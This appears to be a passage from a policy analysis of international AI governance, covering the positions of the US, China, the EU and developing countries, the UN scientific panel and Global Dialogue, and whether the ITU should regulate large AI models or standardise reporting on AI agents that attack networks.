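The United States is the most open opponent of UN rules on AI. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI", Common Dreams reported. The same month, Arielle Roth, head of the American government's telecommunications policy agency, said the United States would fight any attempt to turn the ITU into an internet regulator, according to Convergencia Latina's *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (2026). She also backed the re-election of the ITU's American head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin,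 who later won 164 of 173 votes in Doha. The United States therefore seems to want a well-run ITU with a narrow role.

Earlier American governments were friendlier to UN work on AI. In 2022, Canada and the United States wrote *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs*, one of the drafts behind Resolution 214. GZERO Media's *The UN's AI resolution* reports that the United States brought the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, with support from 123 countries, including China. But that resolution was not binding either, and Devex reported that the Biden administration discouraged the UN's larger ambitions for AI governance. A later American government may therefore drop Kratsios's language and still oppose binding UN rules.

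China wants governments to have a larger international role, though not necessarily through the ITU. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. China presented it mainly as a way to share technology and coordinate rules, especially with developing countries, and did not propose a cap on training. The modest proposal that China made with India and Vietnam in Doha suggests that China was not trying to turn the ITU into an AI regulator.

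The EU has its own binding AI law and is more willing to regulate than the United States. But most of its members refused the Dubai treaty, so their support for AI rules does not mean they would accept the ITU as the place to make them.

Many developing countries prefer UN bodies because they have little say elsewhere. The UN's advisory body on AI counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven major AI initiatives outside the UN. Limits on the largest models would have little direct effect on most of these countries, since they train none, but many of them care more about getting chips, data and trained engineers. Devex reported that the advisory body at one stage called for a $10 billion fund to make AI serve the public. A fund on that scale could help win support for limits, much as funding did for HFCs, but the United States, an obvious donor, is the country least likely to agree.

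### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The ITU helps run both. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. A majority could approve them without the United States because the panel reports evidence and places no duties on governments.

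The panel first met online in March 2026, and in a report that month the ITU expected it to present its first findings at the Dialogue in Geneva in July. The Dialogue met in July, but its task is to let governments compare policies, not to negotiate a treaty. Both bodies cover only civilian AI.

The panel could help a later treaty as expert panels helped the ozone treaty. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the training example shows how much depends on that judgement. If the panel persuaded the American and Chinese governments that racing ahead would endanger their own countries, they would have more reason to accept a limit. A report that only restated governments' disagreements would do little. The United States has already voted against the panel's membership.

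### Should the ITU do more?

Supporters of a larger role for the ITU can point to its nearly universal membership and to engineers who already work on AI. Companies can also join the ITU and help write its standards, although they have no vote at the Plenipotentiary Conference. The ITU already records the frequencies and orbits that satellites use, and that experience might help it run a similar register of the world's largest data centres. But governments register satellites partly to protect them from interference, whereas registering a data centre would mainly give information to a government's rivals.

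The Internet Society accepts ITU studies of AI if they stay technical and don't duplicate work elsewhere. It opposes a wider mandate because only governments vote at the ITU, whereas companies, engineers and civil society groups help run the internet through other bodies. It also fears that another conference on the telecommunication regulations would repeat the split of 2012. Its case against a wider mandate is strong for internet standards, which anyone can help write elsewhere, but weaker for a limit on the most powerful AI, which no open engineering group could make the United States or China obey.

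The better argument against using the ITU for such a limit is that the agency exists to spread communications technology. Its staff know networks but have never had to stop a company from building something, and many of its members value its help in getting people online. A fight over AI limits could damage that work.

Rules on AI agents that attack computer networks would suit the ITU better. Arete News reported that UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, called for mandatory reporting after OpenAI told it about activity that had targeted its system more than 16,000 times. The ITU could develop a common format for such reports and a standard way to identify the agents involved. Most governments would benefit from early warnings, so many might take part without the threat of penalties. Reports about a country's own companies would be the hardest to get, especially if the agents had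 been working for its government.
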